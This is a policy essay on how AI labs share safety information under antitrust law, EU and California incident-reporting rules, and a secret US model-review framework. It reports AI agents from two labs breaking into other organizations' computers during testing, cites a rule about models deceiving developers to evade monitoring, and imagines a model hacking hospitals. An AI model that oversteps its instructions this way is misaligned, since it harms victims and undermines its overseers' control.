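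Every step in that conversation has a safety reason, and the lab may sincerely believe it. Labs could also agree on a high minimum price for models with hacking skills, arguing that it would keep petty criminals from using them. They could set a common release date so that nobody skimps on testing, or slow development so that safety research can catch up. Each agreement might reduce some danger, but it would also spare the labs from competing. Outsiders would find it hard to tell which motive mattered more, especially if the labs had discussed the evidence in a confidential channel.

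The Supreme Court rejected a safety defense in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). An engineers' association had banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI labs, because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who never bought anything from them. But a lab's lawyer must also consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the harm.

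### Guidance from regulators

Companies have had less official guidance on collaborating with competitors since late 2024, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines, issued in 2000. A company can ask either agency for an opinion on a particular plan, but the answer often takes months.

In February 2026 the FTC and the DOJ invited comments on new guidelines. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center at George Mason University, welcomed this and argued that collaboration between AI firms can strengthen competition. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), in its *Response to the FTC and the DOJ's Request for Comment* (2026), asked for explicit protection for collaboration on testing AI models, but not for companies with market power in highly concentrated industries. That condition could exclude some of the Forum's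 members. One specialist surveyed by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in November also wanted guidance, but opposed letting officials weigh safety against harm to competition, because companies could then ask for the same treatment for other social goals.

Guidance from federal agencies would not stop private plaintiffs or states from suing. The Schiff–Banks bill would also protect companies from those suits if the companies share information or coordinate delays to address one of six listed risks, such as help with biological weapons or a substantial loss of human control over AI. A company that relied on the bill would have to prove it had acted in good faith and only to address such a risk. It would also need internal controls to keep the information from being used for anything else. The Justice Department could still ask a court to stop conduct likely to make the danger worse.

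It is unclear how many warnings antitrust law has prevented. Several labs have publicly asked for government action, and Just Security reports that lab employees often blame their lawyers "in off-the-record fora". Outsiders cannot check those remarks, and companies have an interest in blaming the law for their own reluctance. The essay concedes that commercial and personal rivalries may also play a part. The Forum's agreement at least shows that lawyers for six companies were willing to approve exchanging jailbreaks under existing law.

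### The debate over slowing down

In 2026 the labs began to discuss a coordinated slowdown, which is much harder to defend under antitrust law than sharing warnings. The Anthropic Institute said in an essay that Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading labs, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

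On September 12, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals the same day. Six days later, the four consumers filed their antitrust suit. They accept that each company may slow down on its own, but object to an agreement between the companies to do so, which they say gives customers less for their money. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that they trace the alleged agreement to the employees' statement in July.

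A channel like the Forum's could lead labs to pause work on dangerous models. Felstead discusses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett under which labs would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and notify the other labs, which would pause work on similar models until the danger was under control. Forum members already share similar information about capabilities of concern. If each lab decided for itself whether to pause after being notified, there would be no agreement and little legal risk. But a court could treat a mutual promise to pause as illegal per se. Felstead thinks separate contracts between each lab and the same auditor would be easier to defend, although one lab's failed test would still hold back another lab's product.

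He also points out that a pause is more likely to hold if the labs make firm commitments, verify compliance and punish defectors, but that all of these are also evidence of an agreement between competitors. He thinks the cleanest solution is a law requiring labs to stop at specified thresholds, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Legislators could also debate the thresholds in public.

Trump administration officials were suspicious of the labs' motives. The companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption to cover a coordinated slowdown. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions. The administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according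 to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Some in Congress were more receptive. Senators had already tried to add a narrow exemption to the annual defense bill, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown, and questions whether the industry should police itself at all.

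The labs held part of this debate in private. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies were discussing a joint standards body before Amodei's essay appeared. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they later planned to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight. Both stories rely on unnamed sources. A standards body could influence when every lab may release a model, so outsiders have a stronger claim to know about these talks than about the details of a jailbreak.

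In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for AI legislation and described steps that Anthropic had already taken towards them voluntarily. A company that takes such steps without any agreement with its rivals runs little antitrust risk.

### Sharing information about copied models

In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the three labs were using the Forum's channel to detect distillation by Chinese competitors, who were training their models on the outputs of American ones. This kind of exchange can protect both the public and the labs' profits, so it is a useful test of which purpose the channel serves.

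Meserole argued in his testimony that distillation is a safety problem because a copied model can acquire the original's dangerous skills without its safeguards. If the copier releases the model for anyone to download, criminals can use those skills and no company can cut them off. He thinks no effort to secure American power grids, hospitals and similar systems will be effective unless it also addresses distillation. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national security think tank, took a similar view in *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), calling the exchange a strong first step.

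The agreement can also be read as protecting the labs' commercial interests. US officials have estimated that copying models through distillation costs American AI companies billions of dollars a year in lost profits, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat* (2026). Distillation also gives customers cheaper alternatives. If the labs work together to stop it, they protect their prices as well as the public, and they would have reason to do so even if the copied models were harmless.

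Both readings fit the known facts. The Forum's agreement covers unauthorized access to models, and using deceptive accounts to copy a model arguably counts. The safety reading would be more convincing if the labs concentrated on attempts to copy dangerous skills, such as hacking, and ignored attempts to copy a model's writing style. It would also help to know whether they share information about American copiers. There is no public information on either point.

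The labs seem to have been careful to limit their cooperation. Business Today describes the aim as to "spot and block" the copying, but Meserole testified that members had not discussed how to counter distillation, which suggests that they shared only ways to recognize it. The difference matters legally because a lab that recognizes a copier from a rival's description can decide for itself whether to close the account, but if several labs agree to refuse the same customer, a court may treat that as a boycott.

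The exchange is weak evidence that confidentiality encourages candor. A lab is the victim of distillation, so reporting it is less embarrassing than reporting that the lab's own safeguards failed. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed distillation publicly in February, two months before the news about the channel, so confidentiality did not get them to admit a problem they had been hiding. It may still have been necessary for sharing details such as account records and suspicious patterns of prompts, since copiers who saw them could change their methods.

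### Keeping warnings separate from official reports

The Forum's May brief distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Sharing is continuous and usually voluntary, and is meant to help participants learn from each other. Reporting means formally notifying an authority after a particular event, usually because a law requires it, to support oversight of the company. The brief also treats incident response, the work of containing the damage, as a separate task that neither sharing nor reporting can replace. In slides for a government workshop two days later, the Forum said it was "not involved in mandatory incident reporting".

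The brief uses this distinction to argue for legal protection. It predicts that companies will share less if sharing exposes them to penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. It therefore advises lawmakers to ensure that sharing a warning does not by itself trigger a duty to report. It also calls for precise definitions of reportable incidents, written with input from the companies that would have to report. Companies would still share near misses and other early signs of trouble mostly on a voluntary basis.

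The prediction is plausible, since a company that had to file an official report every time it told a rival about a suspicious test result might well stop telling rivals. But the brief gives no example of a member that withheld information for this reason. It relies on the same kind of reasoning as INPO did in the *Critical Mass* case, where the first panel of judges wanted testimony from the workers whose candor was at stake.

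Those who distrust self-regulation think the labs need stronger duties, whatever happens to voluntary sharing. One specialist in the Chamber of Commerce's survey said the major developers had already shown that they lack the incentives to prevent harm, and called for regulation before models are released. The requesters in *Critical Mass* warned that an industry could use a voluntary system to avoid a mandatory one. If near misses are reported only to the Forum, six competitors may know that a type of failure is becoming common, while regulators don't hear about it until one is serious enough to report.

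A law could meet much of the Forum's concern by protecting what a lab tells its rivals about an incident, without exempting the incident itself from reporting rules. Telling rivals about a break-in would not by itself oblige a lab to report it, but the lab would still have to report a break-in that met the legal threshold. Regulators could not use the warning as evidence against the lab, though they could investigate the break-in. The brief does not ask lawmakers to excuse companies from reporting serious incidents, so the Forum might accept such a rule. It would be harder to decide where to set the threshold, and the companies that would have to report have an interest in setting it high.

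### The incidents of summer 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from two Forum members broke into other organizations' computers during testing. One of OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face's servers, and Anthropic's models got into the systems of three organizations that the company has not named. The agreement would have covered a warning about either case, since the Forum lists "model autonomy" among its capabilities of concern. An early warning from the first lab to notice could have prompted the others to search their own test records for similar break-ins.

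There is no public evidence that either lab used the channel. Just Security's essay discusses both the Forum and the Hugging Face break-in but does not say that OpenAI warned the other members. Hugging Face is not a member, so the channel could not have alerted it. The first non-members the Forum planned to include were other frontier developers, not the organizations their models might attack.

The labs may have exchanged warnings privately, through the Forum or otherwise. Because members keep what they share through the Forum secret, the public record would look the same whether the first lab to notice told the others within hours or told them nothing.

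## Confidential safety reports to regulators in Europe and California

Officials at the European Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU), said on July 31 that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the break-ins of summer 2026 before going public, according to Foo in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

The EU and California now require labs to report some dangers to an authority, which keeps most of what it learns confidential. Because these reports are compulsory, confidentiality mainly affects how much a lab discloses in them and whether it reports borderline events.

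### What labs send to Brussels

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, those it classes as posing "systemic risk". In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice detailing how developers can meet their duties under the Act. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* calls the code a voluntary tool. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, but must still obey the Act.

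The people who drafted the Code's safety chapter expected it to apply to only 5 to 15 companies. Signatories report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The table follows the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

| Document | What the AI Office gets | When | What the lab must publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (the lab's general plan for managing risks) | The full text, unredacted | Within five business days of the lab's approving it | A summary, if necessary |
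| Model report (the lab's case for releasing a particular model) | The full text, except where national security law requires redactions | By the model's release, or up to 15 business days later if the lab sends an interim report and the AI Office thinks it is acting in good faith | A summary, if necessary |
| Serious incident report | The dates, the harm, the victims, the chain of events and the lab's response | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Nothing |

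A summary is "necessary" only to the extent that it helps to assess or reduce systemic risks, and the lab may leave out sensitive commercial information. Only the AI Office, which has the full text, can tell whether the lab has left out too much.

In its model report, a lab must explain why it considers the model's risks acceptable and under what conditions that argument would fail. It must include the results of every relevant test, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each, so that it cannot show only the flattering ones. It must also outline how it intends to develop the model over the next six months. Competitors would want to read that outline, so a lab that had to publish it would probably write something vague.

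The deadline for reporting an incident is two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to people's health, their rights, property or the environment. Each deadline runs from when the lab learns that its model was involved. The lab then sends updates every four weeks and a final report, with a root cause analysis, within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Code also says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which addresses the fear of liability without hiding anything.

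A lab may have to update its model report after a near miss, but a near miss alone does not require it to file an incident report.

### What Article 78 keeps confidential

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and everyone else who applies the law to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain. It gives particular protection to intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code (Future of Life Institute, *Article 78*). The European Commission's *Recital 167*, which explains the law's purpose, adds national security and the integrity of legal proceedings, and says confidentiality should make cooperation "trustful and constructive". Neither text lists a company's reputation as protected, but a lab can argue that a failed safety test is confidential business information.

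A post on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 favors companies because regulators must meet an undefined standard of strict necessity, while a company can often block access by asserting that something is confidential. The post appeared a year before the AI Office could enforce these rules, so this was a prediction. A dispute under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, gives it some support. A journalist asked the Commission for a risk assessment that the social media platform X had submitted in 2023, and the Commission refused to consider whether it could release the document. Digital Watch's *European Ombudsman criticises Commission over X risk report access* reports that the European Ombudswoman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, found this unreasonable, but she has no power to make the Commission release anything. The Commission may well also refuse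 to consider requests for a lab's model report.

Under *Article 78*, the Commission can exchange confidential information with authorities outside the EU that have agreed to protect it. A US agency with such an agreement could therefore get information about an American lab from the Commission that the American public cannot see.

Because few people may read the reports, it is important that the AI Office can understand them. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter praised the office's staff but warned that it had too few. They wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, and complained that nobody there was assigned to follow frontier AI development.

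### How the Code was drafted

The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to write the Code, and about 1,000 participants could comment on drafts. The companies the Code would regulate also got their own workshops with the experts. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and another campaign group published *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation of the process based on lobbying papers and interviews with insiders, some of them anonymous.

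Everyone else had much less access. In the general meetings, participants submitted questions in advance and voted for the ones they wanted answered. They could react with emoji but could not unmute themselves or type comments. Sources told the investigators that organizers had promised to circulate minutes of the companies' workshops but never did. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants and did not get one, so she wrote down names from her screen and looked them up afterwards to find allies. According to an essay in Tech Policy Press, leading American companies also had private meetings and saw the latest version of the text when others could not.

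Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier denied any "structural favouring" and said all participants could engage "through the same channels" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). But the European Commission's own *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) mentions workshops that only one group could attend, which is hard to reconcile with his claim. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain offered a better defense. He told the investigators that the process could be seen as a compromise, since the Act did not require the Commission to include civil society. Google complained privately to the Commission that other participants heavily outnumbered developers.

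The campaigners' best evidence that companies shaped the text concerns discrimination. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, for large-scale illegal discrimination to become an optional risk, and the third draft made that change. The final Code requires every signatory to assess four risks (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation) and mentions discrimination only among examples of risks to consider. But the drafters may have had their own reasons for the change, and the companies made this request in papers they sent to national governments, so this evidence doesn't show what the workshops achieved.

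A good reason to meet developers privately is that they may explain how their models fail. But they may also use the meetings to ask for weaker rules. Without the minutes, the other participants could not tell which had happened.

The campaigners also objected to the consultants who helped the Commission run the process, and prepared a complaint to the Ombudsman about conflicts of interest (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). The lead firm, Wavestone, had recently won a Microsoft partner award. Insiders said the consultants mostly organized meetings and summarized comments.

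### California's incident reports

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. They must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat to the public, as Brookings explains.

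The report can be very short. According to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, it must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the lab's internal use of a model. Unlike the EU's Code, the law does not require a root-cause analysis. Members of the public can also report incidents through the same portal.

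Large developers must also send the office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Outsiders may not know that some of these models exist.

The California Legislature's *SB 53* exempts both kinds of report from the California Public Records Act, the state's equivalent of FOIA. The exemption covers the whole category, so a requester can't obtain a particular report by showing that it contains no trade secrets. However, state officials may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes. Legislators could therefore question a lab about an incident the public doesn't know about.

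The public will get an annual summary starting in 2027. Johnson (2025) reported for the news site CalMatters that it will be anonymized, so readers will not learn which models were involved. The summary can show whether incidents are becoming more common, but customers cannot use it to choose a safer product.

SB 53 also defines critical incidents narrowly. For example, losing control of a model counts only if someone is killed or injured. A model's deceiving its developer to evade monitoring counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, the state said the incident fell below the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

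OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the hack it asked California to strengthen the law, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps toward mandatory standards in November.

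That month Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, also concluded that California needs to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They defend the law's basic approach, which trusts companies to manage risks and gives government the means to check their claims. One contributor has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser to the project has joined OpenAI.

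New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, resembles SB 53 but has a shorter reporting deadline. Large developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes both laws, and a similar one in Illinois, as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### One imagined incident

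Suppose a lab has released a model in Europe and the United States, and a software company uses it to maintain its clients' computers. The model goes beyond its instructions and breaks into the systems of two hospitals, one in Lyon and one in San Diego. Nurses in San Diego lose access to drug records for several hours, and a wrong dose injures a patient. The lab discovers its model's role on March 1, 2027, after the danger has passed, and finishes its repairs on April 30.

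| Deadline | AI Office | California's Office of Emergency Services | A rival lab or a citizen |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 6 | Initial report naming the model and the victims, with the chain of events | – | – |
| March 16 | – | The date, a short description and why the incident qualifies | – |
| April 3 | First update | – | – |
| June 29 | Final report with the root cause | – | – |
| 2028 | – | – | California's anonymized summary of the previous year |

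The rival might learn more, and sooner, if the lab warns it through the Frontier Model Forum. Under the Code, signatories should also take account of anything the AI Office tells them about risks, so the office could pass on a warning as long as it reveals no trade secrets. Neither system guarantees that the rival hears about the flaw before it shows up in the rival's own model.

The citizen depends on other sources. Privacy laws may require the hospitals to tell patients about the breach, but the hospitals may not know that an AI model caused it, let alone which one. The lab may publish an updated summary of its model report, with sensitive details removed. A patient in San Diego who wanted to sue the lab would first have to find out that it was involved, and could not get the report simply by asking the official who knew.

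If nobody had been hurt, the lab would still have to report a serious breach to the AI Office, but California would probably receive no report and its annual summary would omit the break-in. Even the duty to tell the AI Office would be open to dispute if the model had escaped during testing, before its release, which is roughly what happened in the summer of 2026.

### Whether reports lead to action

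The AI Office had no power to enforce the rules on these models when the two labs briefed the Commission in July. It gained that power on August 2, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Later that month, the Commission sent questions to more than 30 AI companies, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The Commission did not name the companies, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

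In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Without naming the two labs, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the AI Office's requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

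The Commission also wanted to know whether the break-ins had affected any organizations based in the EU, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. An initial incident report under the Code has to identify the victims, so the labs had apparently not given the Commission enough information to answer this. The labs may still have been investigating in July, or may have thought the Code did not apply.

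These exchanges are better evidence about candor than anything from the Senate forums or the Frontier Model Forum, because a regulator read and judged what the labs volunteered in private. The labs came forward early, but they were about to announce the incidents anyway, and what they volunteered did not satisfy the AI Office. As with the nuclear operators, confidential reporting seems to have needed a regulator with the power to demand more.

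On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both labs, which could begin that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing the labs' replies, Stanciuc writes. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, but may not be able to do so here. The AI Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers the tests in which the models escaped. People familiar with the Commission's plans said it could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the Act does not require labs to report many of the failures they are most likely to discover, because they look for failures during testing.

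The Commission has taken more than four months to get this far, whereas the NRC shut down Peach Bottom a week after learning that its operators were asleep. The comparison is a little unfair, because the NRC had long had clear authority over the plant, which was still running. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) links the Commission's first questions to the summer's incidents, which were international news by then. Outsiders can't tell how much the confidential briefings contributed, or whether the Commission would have pursued the incidents as far if the labs had told no one else.

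Outsiders also can't easily judge how often labs use these channels. MLex (2025) reported that the Commission issued a template for serious incident reports in November 2025. In July, Commission officials did not say whether the two labs' briefings counted as formal reports. Cal OES explains how to file a report in California but does not say how many it has received. The first annual summary may provide a number, but it presumably won't include the Hugging Face hack, the year's best-known incident.

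## The unpublished US framework for reviewing AI models

The EU and California publish the rules that labs must follow but keep much of what the labs report confidential. The US government also withholds the rules of its own program for reviewing AI models before release.

### What the order created

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. It gave federal agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark to test how skilled AI models are at hacking and other cyber operations. A model that scores above a secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify after consulting other officials, according to the law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026). The EU, by contrast, publishes its criteria for which models get the closest scrutiny.

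The agencies had the same 60 days to write a voluntary framework for the labs that build such models. Suppose a lab has nearly finished a model that is unusually good at breaking into computers. The lab asks the government whether the framework covers it and, if so, gives the agencies access for up to 30 days. The lab and the government also choose "trusted partners", perhaps a bank or a power company, to get the model before the public does. The 30 days come before the release to "other trusted partners", according to the order's wording quoted in IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*, so the public may wait considerably longer than a month.

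The order promises labs confidentiality and nondisclosure terms for the models they submit. It also rules out using this part of the order to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

Labs may not feel entirely free to refuse, however. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, sued in federal court. Its *Complaint* (2026) alleges that ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used an export-control power against Anthropic that no agency had ever applied to access to an AI model. Within 90 minutes, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were unavailable worldwide. The government first let a few unnamed trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, then lifted all the controls on June 30. The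 complaint also alleges that OpenAI privately agreed in late June to limit its newest models to partners the government had vetted, but only "on information and belief", which lawyers write when they lack firsthand knowledge. Although the framework did not exist yet, these events give labs a reason to volunteer for it.

### GOLD EAGLE and the 2015 Act

The order also called for a clearinghouse where AI companies and agencies could coordinate on finding and fixing software flaws. The White House announced the clearinghouse on July 14 under the name GOLD EAGLE. According to the press release, it had "already begun to intake and prioritize" flaws from many industries. The White House did not disclose the participating companies, the terms of participation or the legal basis.

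Such a clearinghouse could be useful because AI models now find software flaws faster than people can repair them. If three labs' models find the same flaw in a hospital's software, the supplier may receive three reports while a worse flaw goes unrepaired. A clearinghouse can merge the duplicates and decide which flaws are most urgent. It also holds a long list of unrepaired flaws, which it has good reason to hide from attackers.

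Contributing companies are relying on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which Congress passed to ease antitrust worries about sharing information on cyberattacks. If a company follows the Act's rules, which include removing irrelevant personal details, nobody can successfully sue it for sharing a "cyber threat indicator", such as a description of a software flaw. Rivals can exchange this information to defend against attacks without breaking antitrust law, but the Act does not let them fix prices, boycott anyone, or swap customer lists or business plans. FOIA requesters cannot obtain what companies share with the government under the Act.

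These protections apply only to cybersecurity. The 2015 Act does not protect a lab that tells a rival that its model gives useful help with a biological weapon. The Schiff–Banks bill is meant to fill that gap.

The Act is also temporary. It lapsed for about six weeks in the fall of 2025, and Congress has extended it twice since then, most recently to September 30, 2026. On August 8 the Senate passed a spending bill that would extend it to December 11, but the House's bill did not extend it. The two chambers had not settled the difference when Protect Democracy filed its complaint on September 1. The protections last until December 11 if the Senate's version prevailed, but if the House's did, they ended in September, except for information that companies had already shared.

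When GOLD EAGLE began, a senior official said that without an extension "this effort is fundamentally challenged". This is another prediction that companies will keep quiet without legal protection, but it can be checked against the 2025 lapse. If agencies received far fewer warnings during those six weeks, that would be good evidence that the protections make companies more forthcoming. If they received about as many as usual, the evidence would be less clear, since companies may have expected Congress to renew the Act quickly and carried on as before.

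### How the text stayed secret

On August 3 an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was finished, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The official would not describe the framework's contents. According to the complaint, which cites Axios, the official acknowledged that the text was unclassified but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it "to everyone".

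The next day, the government went over the framework with selected companies at the White House. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were there, and that smaller labs were unhappy about the secrecy. Forlini (2026) reported in *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the government had no plans to publish the text. She described what the companies reviewed as the "current draft", so the framework may not have been as finished as the official had said.

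On August 7, Protect Democracy sent FOIA requests to the White House science office, the Treasury, the part of the Commerce Department that had issued the order to Anthropic, and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy at the White House. The group asked for the complete text of the framework, among other records (Protect Democracy, *Combined FOIA Requests*, 2026). It wanted a quick answer because labs release new models every few weeks or months, and each release may go through the secret review. On August 17, the cyber office replied that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources to search, locate, and review the records", according to a declaration filed by Protect Democracy (2026).

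The group sued on September 1 and asked for an injunction to speed up the release. On September 8, more than two dozen organizations from the left and the right urged the White House to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

In a joint filing on September 15, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four kinds of records: the framework's text, the terms on which AI companies join GOLD EAGLE, the documents identifying the trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programs. But on October 30 the cyber office wrote that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none of them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes this as a refusal despite an agreement the two sides reached in September.

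Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), which summarizes the letter, found no court ruling on the refusal as of November 6. FOIA allows a judge to read disputed records in private before deciding, which would not take long for 60 pages. But courts usually defer to the government when it says disclosure would harm national security.

### What the government withheld

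An agency that withholds records in a FOIA suit normally has to provide a Vaughn index, named after a 1973 case, which describes each record and explains why it was withheld. The index that came with the October letter gives outsiders some information about the program that the White House had not announced.

One entry is a seven-page document dated July 31, titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government gave three grounds for withholding it. The first was FOIA's national security exemption, which covers only information that the government has properly classified. Protect Democracy had stressed in its complaint that it was not asking for classified information and that the framework did not seem to be classified. By October the government was arguing that disclosing the framework could cause "grave damage to national security".

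Either the official who called the framework unclassified in August was wrong, or someone classified it later. The 2009 executive order on classification lets an agency classify a document after someone requests it, but only if a senior official directs or takes part in the decision. If the text was already classified on August 4, everyone who read it at the White House that day needed a security clearance.

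The second reason given was that the 2015 Act requires secrecy. This is hard to follow, because the Act protects information that companies share with the government about threats and defenses, but officials wrote the framework themselves.

The third ground was FOIA's exemption for privileged government documents. It protects drafts and advice, but courts have long held that it does not protect the rules an agency follows. The government also invoked the presidential communications privilege, which can cover final documents. In 2013 a federal judge in Washington refused to apply that privilege to an unclassified presidential directive on foreign development that agencies had circulated widely, because withholding it would amount to governing by "secret law". Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed his own request for the framework, argued in The Daily Signal's *Trump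 Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) that the cyber office and the agencies carrying out the framework "do not have executive privilege".

The government claimed that 28 records were companies' confidential business information, but it did not make that claim for the framework. Most of those records are emails telling labs which trusted partners could use a covered model early. The records cover June 25 to September 17, so officials started approving partners about five weeks before they finished the framework that was supposed to govern those approvals.

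According to the index, the names came from confidential customer lists submitted to the cyber office, presumably by the labs. Courts have strongly protected this kind of information since *Critical Mass* and *Argus Leader*. But the emails show whom the government approved, and that decision did not come from a company. The index also suggests that a hospital network or software company has little chance of becoming a trusted partner unless it already buys from a leading lab.

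The remaining record is a May 24 draft of an executive order on AI security, which the government presented as its only record on the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. The draft apparently includes discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. Courts strongly protect legal advice, so the government may well be entitled to withhold it. A president may not need a statute to accept help that companies volunteer, but restricting who can use a company's product is different, and the public still does not know which law the government thinks allows it. The index lists no record described as the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

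### Who loses from secret rules

Protect Democracy alleges that Congress has not seen the framework and cannot oversee a program whose terms it does not know. Lawmakers also had to decide whether to extend the 2015 Act without knowing how GOLD EAGLE uses it. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, told The Daily Signal it was "disappointing" that the White House had blocked publication. Congress has better tools than FOIA for getting the text. Its committees can subpoena it, and if it really is classified, the intelligence committees can read it in private.

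Companies that did not see the framework have a more immediate problem. A small lab planning a powerful model would want to know how long a review takes, what security the government expects, and how to propose its customers as partners. The labs invited to the White House could start preparing in August. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) makes this argument and notes that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. The complaint goes too far in suggesting that companies subject to the framework cannot know what it requires, since the complaint also alleges that the government showed the framework to a select few.

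Developers of open models could not tell whether the framework applied to them. On August 5, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that some of these models would be exempt, while The Daily Signal reported that the administration was considering including open models. Nine days later, in an article attached to one of the declarations in the suit, the policy scholar Mark MacCarthy argued that the review should cover them. A lab cannot recall an open model after people have downloaded it, so there is a good case for reviewing dangerous ones before release. There is also a case for sparing small developers a review designed for companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars. People who want to join this debate have to guess what the government has already decided.

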